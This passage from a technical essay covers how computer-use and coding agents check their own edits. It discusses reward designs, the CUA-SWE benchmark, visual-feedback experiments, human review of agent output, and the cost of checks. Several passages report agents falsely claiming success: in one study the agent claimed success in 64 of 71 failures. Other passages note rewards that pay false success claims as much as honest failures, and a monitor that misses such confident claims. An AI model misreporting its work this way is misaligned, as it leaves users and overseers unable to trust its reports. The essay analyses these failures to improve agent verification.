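Invented figures illustrate how weak that signal can be. If 5% of edits are wrong and score 0, and a check repairs half of them, checking raises the average reward by 0.025. With eight attempts per group, all including a check, that would rescue an average of one attempt in every five groups. Checks should raise the reward more on the harder tasks that Yang and colleagues favoured, because there are more errors to find. They can also lower the reward if a false alarm leads the agent to spoil correct work or the check uses up the last steps.

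A reward based on the final state also doesn't depend on whether the agent's report is true. A faulty result earns the same score whether the model claims success or runs out of steps, so the reward gives it no reason to be honest about failure. The training tasks were also all meant to be possible. On impossible tasks, which make up about a tenth of OSWorld, the model often continued until it reached the step limit.

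OS-Helix checked its work in some of the runs its designers examined, but they don't report how often it did so before and after reinforcement learning. It may have learned the habit from Claude's demonstrations, and outcome rewards may only have preserved it. The trained model still made hand-off mistakes. In one run, it chose "Don't Save" after a code edit and lost a correct change it had made earlier through the GUI.

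An experiment on stopping suggests why demonstrations may matter. Sahu and Pandey's agent placed a correct order on a copy of the freelance marketplace Fiverr, then sometimes kept going and placed another. At the point where it should have stopped, the untrained agent never chose to. Rewards alone couldn't teach it, because training can't reinforce an action that the agent never tries. When the researchers also trained it on the right action, supplied by a separate completion verifier, it stopped at 97% of such points in new runs, averaged over five training runs. An agent that never reopens a file would probably need examples of doing so too. (The test used only screens where the verifier recommended stopping, so it doesn't show whether the agent had also learned to stop too early.)

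### Rewarding the check itself

As an alternative to scoring only the result, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives each run a process score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent carried out the parts of the task, and a separate pass or fail for the outcome. An agent that finds the right product but can't add it to the cart because of a login wall gets full process credit and fails on the outcome. A process score could reward checking the screen, but only if the scoring rubric lists that check.

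*SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025) rewards evidence more directly. Its phone agents finish by submitting a few numbered steps from their history as proof. Each step consists of an action and what the device returned, so the agent can't replace it with a flattering summary. If the history doesn't contain good evidence, the agent may take extra actions to get some. For instance, after adding a browser extension, it could look for the new icon in the toolbar.

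The reward has four parts:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{validity}} + R_{\text{complete}} + R_{\text{concise}}.$$

An agent earns a reward of 0.2 for relevant evidence and another 0.8 for proof of success. A badly formatted answer reduces the reward by 1, and each extra piece of evidence reduces it slightly. The judge must assume that anything the evidence doesn't show didn't happen. Evidence of failure also counts as relevant, so an agent can earn 0.2 for showing that it failed. But it earns the same 0.2 for falsely claiming success with relevant evidence, so the reward gives it no incentive to be honest about failure.

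On AndroidLab, a benchmark of 138 phone tasks, the open model Qwen3-8B solved 10.1% with prompting alone and 19.6% after training on an existing set of demonstrations. Training on demonstrations that included evidence brought it to 26.8%, and reinforcement learning with the new reward brought it to 36.2%. These gains don't isolate the effect of rewarding evidence, because the two sets of demonstrations came from different sources and no run used reinforcement learning with a reward for success alone. The agents read a text description of the screen, which avoids the visual mistakes a desktop agent can make.

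The clearest case of training for verification is the judge by Wang and colleagues, which only decides whether another agent succeeded. It writes a list of checks and sends any it can't settle to a second model, which operates the machine to investigate them. In training, the judge gets a higher reward for a correct verdict if it didn't use a probe, but a wrong verdict is penalized more heavily without one. Failing to reach a verdict gets the lowest reward.

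The judge learns from this reward what to look for and when to stop. One task required notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, prompted to act as the judge, requested a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict. The trained judge requested a slide without notes, and one such slide was enough to show that the task had failed.

On OSWorld, training raised a four-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the scripts from 73.7% to 82.0%. This only matched GPT-5.4, which reached 81.9% with a prompt alone, but the small judge did better than GPT-5.4 on phone and web tasks that it hadn't trained on. Wang and colleagues then used the small judge's verdicts to train a working agent. The share of tasks the agent completed within four attempts rose by 3.21 percentage points, or nine of 280 tasks. However, the working agent was again rewarded only for the final result.

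## Checking a running application after code changes

The edits discussed so far have mostly been to documents and settings. In software development the code is the product, and after every edit someone has to check that the program does what the user wanted. Developers do this partly with tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare the result with an expected one. A coding agent can run those tests, and it can also start the program, operate it in a browser or desktop window, and correct what looks wrong.

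### A form with a missing button

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a sign-up form to a website. The agent places an email field 360 pixels wide at the left edge of the page, followed by a 16-pixel gap and a "Join" button. The page cuts off anything beyond its right edge. The project's tests enter an address, trigger the button and confirm that the site stores the address. They all pass, because they run in a simulated page that doesn't calculate layout.

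The agent then tries the form in a browser.

| Step | Agent's action | What the browser shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the form in a window 1,280 pixels wide | Field and button side by side |
| 2 | Narrows the window to 375 pixels, about the width of a phone | The field, but no button |
| 3 | Reads the layout code | (The button starts at pixel 376, just past the edge) |
| 4 | Lets the button drop to a new line when there is no room, and reloads | Button below the field |
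| 5 | Types an address and presses the button | A confirmation message |
| 6 | Widens the window again | Field and button side by side |

The agent finds the fault only because it tries a narrow window. A screenshot from step 1 would have looked fine. Step 5 is needed because a visible button may still do nothing, and step 6 is needed because the repair could have broken the wide layout.

Reloading an application, like reopening a document, matters because the screen may show an old version. A browser usually runs a packaged copy of the code, called a bundle, which can be older than the source files. In one attempt recorded in *CUA-SWE*, an agent changed what the Enter key did in a list of recipients. Direct tests of the new code passed, but the browser still showed the old fault, which the agent attributed to an outdated bundle.

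### How CUA-SWE tests this

*CUA-SWE*, a benchmark from September 2026, has 105 tasks: 36 on websites, 29 on games, 20 on mobile apps and 20 on DevOps tools, which run and monitor software services. In one game, picking up a single item changes the counter from 0/2 to 2/2. The agent has to fix the counter without breaking item collection or the end of the level.

Each model worked under two conditions. With code-only access it could read and edit the source, build the program, run the available tests and write its own. It could also use scripts to check how the program behaved. Claude Fable 5 repaired a restart fault in the game 2048 without seeing the game, by loading the game's code into a script, simulating held keys and restarts, and inspecting the board afterwards.

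With hybrid access, the model could also start the application, take screenshots, click, drag, scroll, type, hold down keys and resize the window. It was not allowed to read the page's underlying structure or fetch data directly from the running application, so it had to learn about the program by looking at it.

Hidden tests grade a clean copy of the project with the agent's changes applied. Each part of the score is 0 or 1:

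$$S = V_{\text{task}} \times V_{\text{reg}} \times V_{\text{perm}} \times U.$$

The first three factors represent whether the agent did what the task asked, preserved existing behaviour and changed only permitted files. $U$ is 1 if the agent followed the tool rules. A correct repair therefore scores zero if the agent broke those rules.

Before accepting a task, the designers confirmed that the original program failed the hidden tests, a known good repair passed them, and some plausible but incomplete repairs failed. In one task, clearing a date field should remove the date, but typing an invalid date should keep the old one, so a repair that removes the date in both cases must fail the tests.

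### What access to the screen added

Every model in the table below did at least as well with hybrid access as with code only in each domain. Each cell gives the success rate with code only, then with hybrid access, from one attempt per task.

| Domain | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 27.8% → 66.7% | 19.4% → 58.3% | 19.4% → 47.2% | 30.6% → 55.6% |
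| Games | 17.2% → 37.9% | 10.3% → 10.3% | 13.8% → 17.2% | 10.3% → 17.2% |
| DevOps | 0% → 80.0% | 0% → 55.0% | 5.0% → 55.0% | 0% → 65.0% |
| Mobile | 0% → 55.0% | 0% → 45.0% | 5.0% → 40.0% | 0% → 30.0% |

Averaged over the four domains, GPT-6 Astra rose from about 11% to 59.9%, but most of this gain has little to do with checking. In 63 of the 105 tasks, including all the DevOps and mobile tasks, part of the requirement appears only in the application's materials, such as a drawing of connected gears or a service's displayed rules. A code-only agent can't see those materials, so it has to guess what to build.

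In the other 42 tasks, the requirement appears in the instruction or in readable code, so they are a better test of whether looking at the result helps. Hybrid access made almost no difference on these tasks, averaged over eight models.

| Tasks | Number | Code only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, requirement in text or code | 22 | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| Web, requirement partly in the application | 14 | 8.9% | 50.9% |
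| Games, requirement in text or code | 20 | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| Games, requirement partly in the application | 9 | 2.8% | 26.4% |

The web average of zero is misleading, though. GPT-6 Astra went from solving six of those 22 tasks to solving twelve, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell from three to none. Sonnet's score fell largely because it broke the tool rules. Over all 36 web tasks with hybrid access, 18 of its repairs passed the hidden tests, but all 18 scored zero for breaking those rules.

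Across the eight models, 35 correct web repairs scored zero in this way. The published figures don't divide them between the two kinds of task, but they do limit the possible gains. If every correct repair had counted, the average gain would have been between 3 and 20 points on the 22 tasks and at most about 2.5 points on the 20 games. So the screen probably helped with ordinary web repairs, by an uncertain amount, and hardly helped with the games.

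Results also vary from one attempt to the next. GPT-6 Astra solved 37.9% of the games on its first attempt, 62.1% in at least one of three attempts, and 34.5% in all three.

### Where the attempts failed

Reviewers studied 84 failed attempts with hybrid access. In 61, the repair was wrong or incomplete. In 59, the agent had not gathered some relevant evidence, and in 82 it left relevant behaviour unchecked or checked an old version. These categories overlap, and a second reviewer agreed with the first only about half the time on the wrong-repair and missing-evidence categories.

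Incomplete checking was nearly as common in successful attempts, where reviewers found it in 36 of 41. It is therefore hard to attribute any particular failure to a skipped check.

In one drawing program, GPT-6 Astra repaired the resizing of a nested object, then tried what a user would do next and dragged the object beyond its frame. The program lost the selection, so the agent fixed that too and passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 made the first repair but submitted without trying the drag, leaving the second fault in place.

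Looking again also helped in Hextris, a falling-block game. The score should have reached 27 after a chain of matches but stopped at 9. It still stopped at 9 after the agent's first edit, so the agent kept investigating and found a fix that passed the hidden tests.

Core Ball, in which the player attaches pins to a turning ball, shows the limit of this approach. The agent played through four attachments and a restart without seeing a problem, but the repair failed the hidden tests. One reason was that the program registered each impact at the next tick of its simulation instead of at the exact moment of contact, a difference not visible in a screenshot.

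The agent's own tests can be wrong too. In a mobile scheduling task, GPT-6 Astra misread some of the links between jobs in an image of a wall chart, then wrote tests that contained the same mistake, and the tests passed. A code agent's read-back is unreliable for the same reason, since it can repeat the original error.

### Experiments that add or remove the looking

For software, several groups have run something close to the ablation that is missing for document edits.

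In *WebGen-Agent*, Lu, Ren and colleagues (2025) built 101 websites from written requests and added one kind of feedback at a time. In *Coding with Eyes*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a system recreate 984 desktop applications from screenshots and instructions. *GameDevBench* (2026) covers tasks in a game engine. *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra drawing pictures through code when it can see the canvas and when it can't.

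| Source | Product | Without visual feedback | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* | Drawings | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | Desktop applications | 24.8% | 28.3% |
| Lu and colleagues | Websites | 45.9% | 49.9% |
| *GameDevBench* | Games | 41.1% | 52.0% |

The gains range from under 3 points to nearly 11. They are large enough to make visual checks worthwhile, but most of the desktop applications still failed even with visual feedback. The four scores measure different things, so the table doesn't show that visual feedback helps games most. The gain for games is also somewhat at odds with the near-zero result for games in *CUA-SWE*, perhaps because one benchmark tests new work in a game engine and the other mostly tests repairs to timing and physics.

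Two of these experiments separate looking at a picture from using the program. For Lu and colleagues, a screenshot of the landing page raised the share of working functions by only 0.7 points. Adding an agent that clicked through the site raised it by another 3.3. The screenshot did more for appearance, which rose from 3.0 to 3.6 out of 5. (One caution is that the same vision model gave the feedback and later graded the functions, so the system may have learned to satisfy that model's particular habits.)

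Liu and colleagues found much the same. Letting an agent operate the program and describe its faults in words raised the success rate from 24.8% to 27.6%. Adding a screenshot of each fault for the repairing agent raised it by only 0.65 percentage points, or about six applications. If the form's button is missing, the sentence "at 375 pixels the button is off the page" gives the repairing agent most of the information it needs.

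Feedback can also make an application worse. When the website agent fixed functions, the appearance score fell from 3.6 to 3.4. Lu and colleagues dealt with this by saving every version, returning to a good one after repeated errors, and submitting the best. This brought the appearance score to 3.8 and the share of working functions to 52.6%.

*LiveWorkspace* (2026) measured this kind of damage by giving GPT-5.2 one round to correct a web page so that it matched a reference image. The model broke an average of 14.6 previously correct page elements when it worked from screenshots, and about 5 when it had a structured list of the differences. A screenshot can show that something is wrong without showing which line of code to change, so an agent working from one may change too much.

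The agent also has to look closely at what it is meant to produce. In *AnimWeb-Bench*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Codex to recreate 124 animated web pages from videos. Codex tended to shrink the video frames into a grid and work from that. Instructing it to inspect each frame at full size improved its motion scores by 11.6% to 15.6%. Also letting it record and view its own page brought a smaller further gain of 4.0% to 7.0% for motion, and almost none for still appearance.

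### How this compares with software tests

*ReLook* (2025) calls unit tests "pixel-blind" for work on the visible part of a website. A unit test runs one small piece of code, so testing the sign-up function doesn't show where the button is on the page. There are other ways to check a change besides unit tests and screenshots.

| Check | What it observes | What it can miss | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
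| Unit test | The output or state of one piece of code | Layout, and faults between pieces | High |
| Scripted browser test | A real page's response to a fixed series of actions | Anything the script doesn't measure | High if data, window size and timing are fixed |
| Page structure | Names, positions and states of elements | Colour, and often overlap or distortion | High for the same page |
| Screen check | The page as drawn, and its response to use | Hidden state, brief events, untried sizes | Lower, since the model may act or judge differently each time |

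A scripted browser test could catch the missing button by opening the page at 375 pixels wide and comparing the button's position with the window's edge. A test that checks only whether the button exists would miss the problem. A test that clicks the button might miss it too, because some testing tools first scroll an element into view, which may work even where a user has no way to scroll.

Reading the page's structure would catch the fault too, since the structure gives the button's position as 376. The weakness is in faults that position alone doesn't express. Liu and colleagues graded their desktop applications through the accessibility tree, the description of an interface that Linux provides for tools such as screen readers. It lists components and gives their positions and visibility, but doesn't directly give their colours. So the graders used the positions to find the right pixels,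 and accepted a colour if

$$\sqrt{(\Delta R)^2 + (\Delta G)^2 + (\Delta B)^2} < 80,$$

where each $\Delta$ is the difference in red, green or blue on a scale from 0 to 255. This is exactly repeatable and fairly loose. Black text could turn dark grey, at 46 on each scale, and still pass.

Fixed rules also did badly at finding overlaps, misalignment and odd proportions. For those, Liu and colleagues trained a small model to rate the screenshot against the original on a scale from 0 to 1. Its average error was 0.09, which is accurate enough to spot a collapsed layout but perhaps not a button a few pixels out of place.

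The hidden tests in *CUA-SWE* show how much a scripted test can cover once its author knows the fault. For the game 2048, they start from three fixed random seeds, hold down a key through every kind of restart, and compare the new board with the expected one. They also check that holding a key still works in normal play. A person would struggle to repeat these checks reliably by hand.

But somebody first had to notice that a held key spoiled the new board. The agent should explore the running program for unanticipated faults, then write a scripted test for each one it finds. In the sign-up example, it should add a test with the window 375 pixels wide before it finishes. Otherwise the next edit could hide the button again, and the agent making that edit might not try a narrow window.

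### What coding products give a reviewer

Commercial coding agents have done this kind of check since 2025. That September, OpenAI let the cloud version of Codex open a browser, look at the page it had built, revise it and attach a screenshot to the proposed change. Google's Antigravity followed in November with agents that operate a browser and produce "artifacts", including plans, screenshots and browser recordings. The user can comment on these without reading all the code.

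A recording is usually better evidence than a screenshot for anything that moves or responds. It can show that pressing the "Join" button works, not just that the button is visible. Neither a recording nor a screenshot covers window sizes the agent didn't try. A reviewer of the sign-up form would do best with images at both widths, the actions the agent took and a list of what it left untested.

Independent measurements of these features are scarce. Liu and colleagues manually tested the Kimi agent, which can debug graphical programs from screenshots, on 80 applications. It solved 18.75%, compared with 16.25% for its underlying model alone and 25% for the same model in their own system. The agent solved two more applications than the model alone, which could easily be chance.

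### How people treat a passing check

A person often has to decide whether to accept an agent's work, whatever the agent attaches to it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a study from October, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people make that decision. Each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had an obvious defect that made the supplied checks fail in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement.

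The researchers told participants at the start that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 usable cases. In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

People relied on the supplied checks alone in only six of the 71 cases. The problems arose later, when people tried to check for themselves.

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
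|---|---|
| Did some further checking | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two by less targeted routes, which brings the total to 28.)

The largest loss was between the first two rows. In 23 cases, people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code, without saying what might be wrong. One task added up a customer's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not expose that error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five other cases, the output revealed the error, but people didn't understand what it meant.

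Participants' confidence was a poor predictor of whether they had found the defect. The time they spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Skill also seemed to matter, with beginners fixing 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

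These percentages come from code checks on short exercises with planted faults, so they shouldn't be applied to screenshots. Screenshots might work better, because a reviewer can quickly see that a button is missing. They might also work worse, because a good-looking screenshot of the wide layout doesn't show that a narrow one exists. The finding that seems most likely to apply to screenshots is that reviewers need help deciding what to try more than they need another sign that something passed.

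Seeing their own mistakes appeared to help participants. After three tasks, they learned how their solutions had actually performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the increase. A visible failure had a less lasting effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, though only six people were in that group.

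## What a check costs and when it pays

A person can reopen a spreadsheet and glance at it in a few seconds. An agent needs a model call for almost every action, so the same check takes noticeable time and costs money. If the agent misjudges what it sees, it may also spoil a correct file.

### The price of one check

A full screen check after a code edit has six parts.

| Part | When the agent can skip it |
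|---|---|
| Close the application | The file wasn't open |
| Answer the save prompt | The window held no unsaved changes |
| Reopen the file | Never |
| Go to the sheet, page or cell that changed | It is already in view |
| Scroll through the rest | The document fits on one screen |
| Judge the result against the request | Never |

The sensor-readings example needed only three extra actions, and the agent judged the result in the same call that declared the task done.

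Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that an average Agent S3 task with GPT-5 used 35 model calls, cost $0.72 and took 891 seconds. That is about 2 cents and 25 seconds per call, so six more calls would add about 12 cents and two and a half minutes.

This is only an estimate, because the researchers didn't measure the checks separately. Delays at the model provider raised the average time. Based on the median task, which took 626 seconds, six calls would take under two minutes. But if Agent S3's reflection model also runs after every action, six actions require twelve calls, which cost about 25 cents and take about five minutes.

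Newer agents are much faster. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) timed dozens of agent configurations on 50 OSWorld tasks they selected to represent the benchmark. The table divides their average times per task by the number of model responses. It assumes one action per response, except for GPT-6 Astra, which averages about three actions per response and would need two responses.

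| Agent | One response | Six-action check | Added to an average task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 (2025) | 2 cents, 25 s | 12 cents, 152 s | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 2.4 cents, 5 s | 15 cents, 32 s | 37% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.6 cents, 7 s | 3.5 cents, 41 s | 32% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 9 cents, 15 s | 18 cents, 31 s | 34% |

A check now takes about a quarter of the time it took in 2025, but it costs slightly more with the two more expensive models. It has also become a larger part of the job, because these agents finish an OSWorld task in so few responses that a full check adds about a third to the total.

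Sending several actions in one response saves time. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited GPT-6 Astra to one action per response, at a higher effort setting, its score stayed the same but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. Only some of the actions in a check are suited to this. If the agent sends the actions to close Calc, open the file and press Ctrl+End all at once, and a save prompt appears, the later keystrokes go to the prompt. It is safer to look at the screen after closing the application and then send the remaining actions together.

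A faster connection to the desktop doesn't necessarily save time. The usual set-up waits two seconds after each action before taking a screenshot. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version that returned screenshots within milliseconds, and GPT-6 Astra's average time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. The screenshots could arrive before the application had responded. In one case, the agent opened a "Save As" window, got a screenshot that didn't show it, and 5.8 seconds later asked for another screenshot. Restarting an office program usually takes longer than opening a small window, so a screen check needs the pause more than most actions do.

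### Why late checks cost more

Agents usually send the model the history of the run with every call, so calls get longer as the run goes on. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) timed two agents on 39 OSWorld tasks and found that late steps could take three times as long as early ones. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions used about 1% of one agent's time and 3% of the other's. Model calls took nearly all the rest.

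A check of finished work comes near the end of a run, when calls are slowest. If the time per step rises steadily to three times its starting value, the last steps take 1.5 times the average. Agent S3's two and a half minutes would become nearly four.

The rate of spending also rises as tasks get longer. Aggarwal and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 at low effort cost 2.4 cents per response on OSWorld and 6.3 cents on OSWorld 2.0, where tasks took about ten times as many responses. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long command-line tasks, reports that the first hour of work accounted for 18% of spending, the second for 31% and the third for 51%.

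A check makes up a smaller share of the cost of a long task than of a short one. On OSWorld 2.0, a check that takes six Claude Opus 5 responses would cost about 38 cents, while the average task cost $10. Skipping the check saves about 4% of that cost but risks wasting the rest if the agent misses an error.

Checking right after the code edit takes less work than waiting until the end, and it stops the agent from building on a bad file. But later actions can still damage a file that passed.

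### What OS-Symphony paid to check every step

The best published figures on the cost and benefit of checking come from OS-Symphony. Yang and colleagues ran it on OSWorld with GPT-5 Mini and a 50-step limit, with and without its reflection agent, which keeps a summary of the whole run and its most important screenshots. They also tested a version of the agent that remembered only the most recent steps.

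| Version | Tokens per task | Steps per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 535,000 | 18.5 | 54.38% |
| Reflection with short memory | 843,000 | 14.9 | 54.01% |
| Full reflection | 900,000 | 15.2 | 58.05% |

Full reflection used 68% more tokens and solved about 13 more of the 361 tasks, or roughly 10 million extra tokens per additional success. It also saved about three steps per task, presumably because the agent abandoned failing approaches sooner. A check at the very end of a task can't offset its token use this way, because few steps remain.

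The 3.67-point gain could be partly luck, since it is less than twice the 2.1-point standard error estimated earlier for VLAA-GUI. The gain was largest on tasks that span several applications, where success rose from 39.23% to 47.37%.

Reflection helped partly by detecting when the agent needed instructions. OS-Symphony can search the web for tutorials, and its reflection agent tells it when it seems stuck. Without the search tool, reflection raised the success rate by only 1.9 points, from 51.90% to 53.78%.

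The version with short memory cost nearly as much as the full one but brought no improvement. Yang and colleagues conclude that skipping reflection can be better than doing it poorly.

This experiment tested a check on every step. Checking only after code edits would add much less overhead, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain.

### When a check raises the success rate

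Suppose that a task succeeds if one code edit is right and fails if it is wrong. Five quantities then determine whether a check helps:

- $p$, the chance that the edit is wrong,
- $d$, the share of wrong edits that the check catches,
- $r$, the chance that the agent repairs an error it has caught,
- $f$, the chance that the check rejects a correct edit, and
- $h$, the chance that this false alarm leads the agent to ruin the correct edit.

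Without a check, the success rate is $1-p$. With one, a correct edit survives with probability $1-fh$, and a wrong edit ends up correct with probability $dr$. The success rate becomes $(1-p)(1-fh) + pdr$, so the gain is

$$G = p\,d\,r - (1-p)\,f\,h.$$

The first term counts the errors that the agent repairs, and the second counts the correct edits that it spoils.

Take the invented values $d = 0.6$, $r = 0.7$, $f = 0.05$ and $h = 0.5$. If 15% of edits are wrong, the check raises the success rate by 4.2 points. If only 3% are wrong, it lowers the success rate by 1.2 points, because there are few errors left to repair and many correct edits to spoil. The break-even point is

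$$p^* = \frac{fh}{dr + fh} \approx 0.056.$$

So a check that helps a mediocre code agent can harm a good one. With these values of $d$, $r$ and $h$, the check helps only if the error rate is at least about 1.2 times the false-alarm rate. Upgrading the code agent but keeping the old checker may therefore lower the success rate. If a better model does both jobs, $p$ and $f$ may fall together, and the check can still help, though by less.

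The remaining errors may also be harder to catch. In January 2026, Yang and colleagues found that giving OS-Symphony five attempts, with the model's output made more random on each attempt, raised its success rate from 65.84% to 79.40%. Many of its failures were therefore slips that it could avoid on another try. GPT-6 Astra is far more consistent. When Aggarwal and colleagues ran it five times on 50 tasks, it got full marks every time on 42 tasks and never on six, and its results varied on only two.

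If an agent fails a task in the same way every time, it has probably misunderstood something, or the benchmark's grader is at fault. A check by the same model is unlikely to help in either case. If $dr$ fell from 0.42 to 0.2, the break-even error rate would rise from 5.6% to about 11%.

Reducing the harm from false alarms may be easier. The agent could save a copy of the code agent's version before repairing it, then compare the two before finishing. If that lowered $h$ from 0.5 to 0.1, the break-even point would fall to about 1.2%, and checking would again help an agent with a 3% error rate, by 0.8 points. OS-Symphony's prompt contains a partial safeguard. After a mistake in a document, the orchestrator must first try undo, then close the file without saving and reopen it. This recovers a correct edit only if the agent hasn't already saved over it.

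Harder tasks should keep $p$ high for some time. In June 2026, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reported that frontier agents solved 79–83% of the original OSWorld tasks, but the best agent fully completed only 20.6% of the new ones. GPT-6 Astra has since done much better. These results are for whole tasks rather than code edits, but they suggest that a check that no longer helps on short tasks may still help on long ones.

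### A measured example

No published study gives all five quantities for a screen check of code edits, but a monitoring system for OSWorld comes close enough to illustrate the formula with real numbers.

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, watched an agent for signs of trouble without making any extra model calls. The signs included unusually long output, repeated visits to the same screen, and phrases such as "not working" in the agent's reasoning. At each step $t$, the monitor combines the signs into a score $S_t$ and updates a running total:

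$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5).$$

A few odd steps don't matter much, because the total falls back when the run returns to normal. If the total passes a threshold, the alarm goes off and a stronger model looks at the task, the plan, the recent steps and the screen. It then offers a correction or makes the agent plan again. The researchers set the threshold using successful runs to limit the rate of false alarms.

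| Quantity | Count | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that failed without help ($p$) | 71 of 361 | 20% |
| Failed tasks on which the alarm went off in a new run ($d$) | 38 of 70 | 54% |
| Of those, tasks that then succeeded ($r$) | 23 of 38 | 61% |
| Successful runs that triggered the alarm ($f$) | 46 of 290 | 16% |
| Of those, tasks that failed in a new run with help ($h$) | 8 of 46 | 17% |

(The researchers left one of the 71 failures out of the new runs because they had used it as a case study.)

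The system gained 23 successes and lost 8, which raised the share of tasks solved from 80.3% to 84.5%. The formula gives the same gain of 4.2 points, with a break-even failure rate of about 8%. If the agent improved enough to fail less often than that, the same monitor and helper would do more harm than good unless the other values in the formula improved too.

Kumar and colleagues say that 13 of the 23 repairs are consistent with ordinary variation between runs, and some of the eight losses could also be due to such variation.

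### Adding the price and the harm

A higher success rate may still not be worth paying for. Let $V$ be how much more a correct result is worth to the user than a wrong one, and let $c$ be the full cost of the check. The check pays if

$$G V > c.$$

With a gain of 4.2 points and Agent S3's price of 12 cents, the check pays if a correct result is worth about $3 more than a wrong one, which is true of most paid work. If someone is waiting for the agent, the delay matters more than the price of the model. If their time is worth $30 an hour, two and a half minutes costs another $1.27, which raises the threshold to about $33. At the price and speed of Claude Opus 5, the threshold would be about $10.

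An undetected error can cost far more than the work itself. If a payroll sheet has one wrong column, the agent's user may pay a hundred people the wrong amount before anyone notices, but a wrong font in a private note does almost no damage. Checking is therefore most worthwhile before an action the agent can't undo, such as sending a file or submitting a form.

Catching an error has some value even if the agent can't repair it, as long as the agent tells the user. If an honest report of failure did no harm, the break-even error rate with the invented values above would fall from 5.6% to 4%, because every caught error would count toward the benefit of checking, not just the repaired ones.

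Current agents rarely give that warning. In the unassisted runs by Kumar and colleagues, the agent claimed success in 64 of the 71 failures and never used its "fail" action in about 9,100 calls. A separate component did refuse 20 of the 27 impossible tasks before the agent started. Until agents report failures more reliably, a designer should expect checks to help mainly through the errors that agents repair.

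### Checking everything or checking by risk

Agent S3's rule is to check every code edit. The alternative is to check only edits that are likely to be wrong or would do serious harm if they were. Suppose that 100 edits include 20 risky ones, of which 40% are wrong, and 80 routine ones, of which 3% are wrong. The expected results below use the same invented values for the check.

| Policy | Checks | Errors repaired | Correct edits ruined | Net gain |
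|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every edit | 100 | 4.37 | 2.24 | 2.13 |
| Check only the risky edits | 20 | 3.36 | 0.30 | 3.06 |

Choosing which edits to check by their risk costs a fifth as much as checking everything and leaves more files correct. It misses about one error that checking everything would have fixed, but it avoids ruining about two correct edits.

This works only if the system can tell which edits are risky. Kumar and colleagues could do so fairly well for whole runs. The fifth of runs that their method ranked riskiest contained 52% of the failures. About half the runs in that group failed, compared with 12% of the others. The number of tokens the agent had written alone predicted failure almost as well as their full method, so a designer could start with that.

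Targeted help also fixed as many tasks as a broader approach. When the stronger model planned all 70 failed tasks from the start, it fixed 23. The alarm system also fixed 23, but used the stronger model on only 38 tasks. The two approaches gave different kinds of help, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the alarm.

Such a monitor tends to miss failures like a bad code edit. The monitor detected 61% of failures on tasks that span several applications, where a struggling agent often keeps trying for a long time, but none on tasks in the document editor. The failures it missed were usually short and uneventful, and ended in a confident claim of success. A code agent that edits the wrong copy of a file and returns DONE would look much the same. Kumar and colleagues say that these failures need a separate check when the agent claims to have finished.

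For code edits, the signs of risk should come from the edit itself. Earlier examples suggest looking for new formulas, layout changes, more than one file with the same name, and a session that ended without DONE. A simple program could look for most of these in the code agent's report, without relying on the agent's confidence. The harm an error could cause should count too, so an edit to a payroll sheet deserves a check even if it looks routine.

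Risk thresholds also go out of date. When Kumar and colleagues applied their monitor unchanged to runs planned by a stronger model, its false-alarm rate tripled. A designer who changes the model should therefore measure the error and false-alarm rates again. Checking a small random sample of the edits that the system classifies as safe would provide some of that data and would also show whether the system misses a kind of error.

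Making every check very short is a less promising way to save money. When Kumar and colleagues asked a model to judge from a single screenshot whether something had gone wrong, it did no better than chance. They weren't testing checks of code edits, but their result suggests spending the same money on fewer, more thorough checks.

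## Checking under a limit on steps

A run ends at the step limit whether or not the agent has checked its work, so the agent has to leave enough steps for any check worth making. How tight the limit is depends partly on what the system counts as a step.

### One limit inside another

In Agent S3, a code session that starts at outer step $t$ ends with the screenshot for step $t+1$, so up to 20 rounds of code count as one step. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues write that the screen check "consumes environment steps".

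The sensor-readings example shows how much this distorts the comparison.

| | Steps | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Code session | 1 | 8 (one to delegate, six rounds, one summary) |
| Screen check | 3 | 3 |

The check accounts for three quarters of the steps but only about a quarter of the model calls. If the code agent had used all 20 rounds, its session would still have counted as one step.

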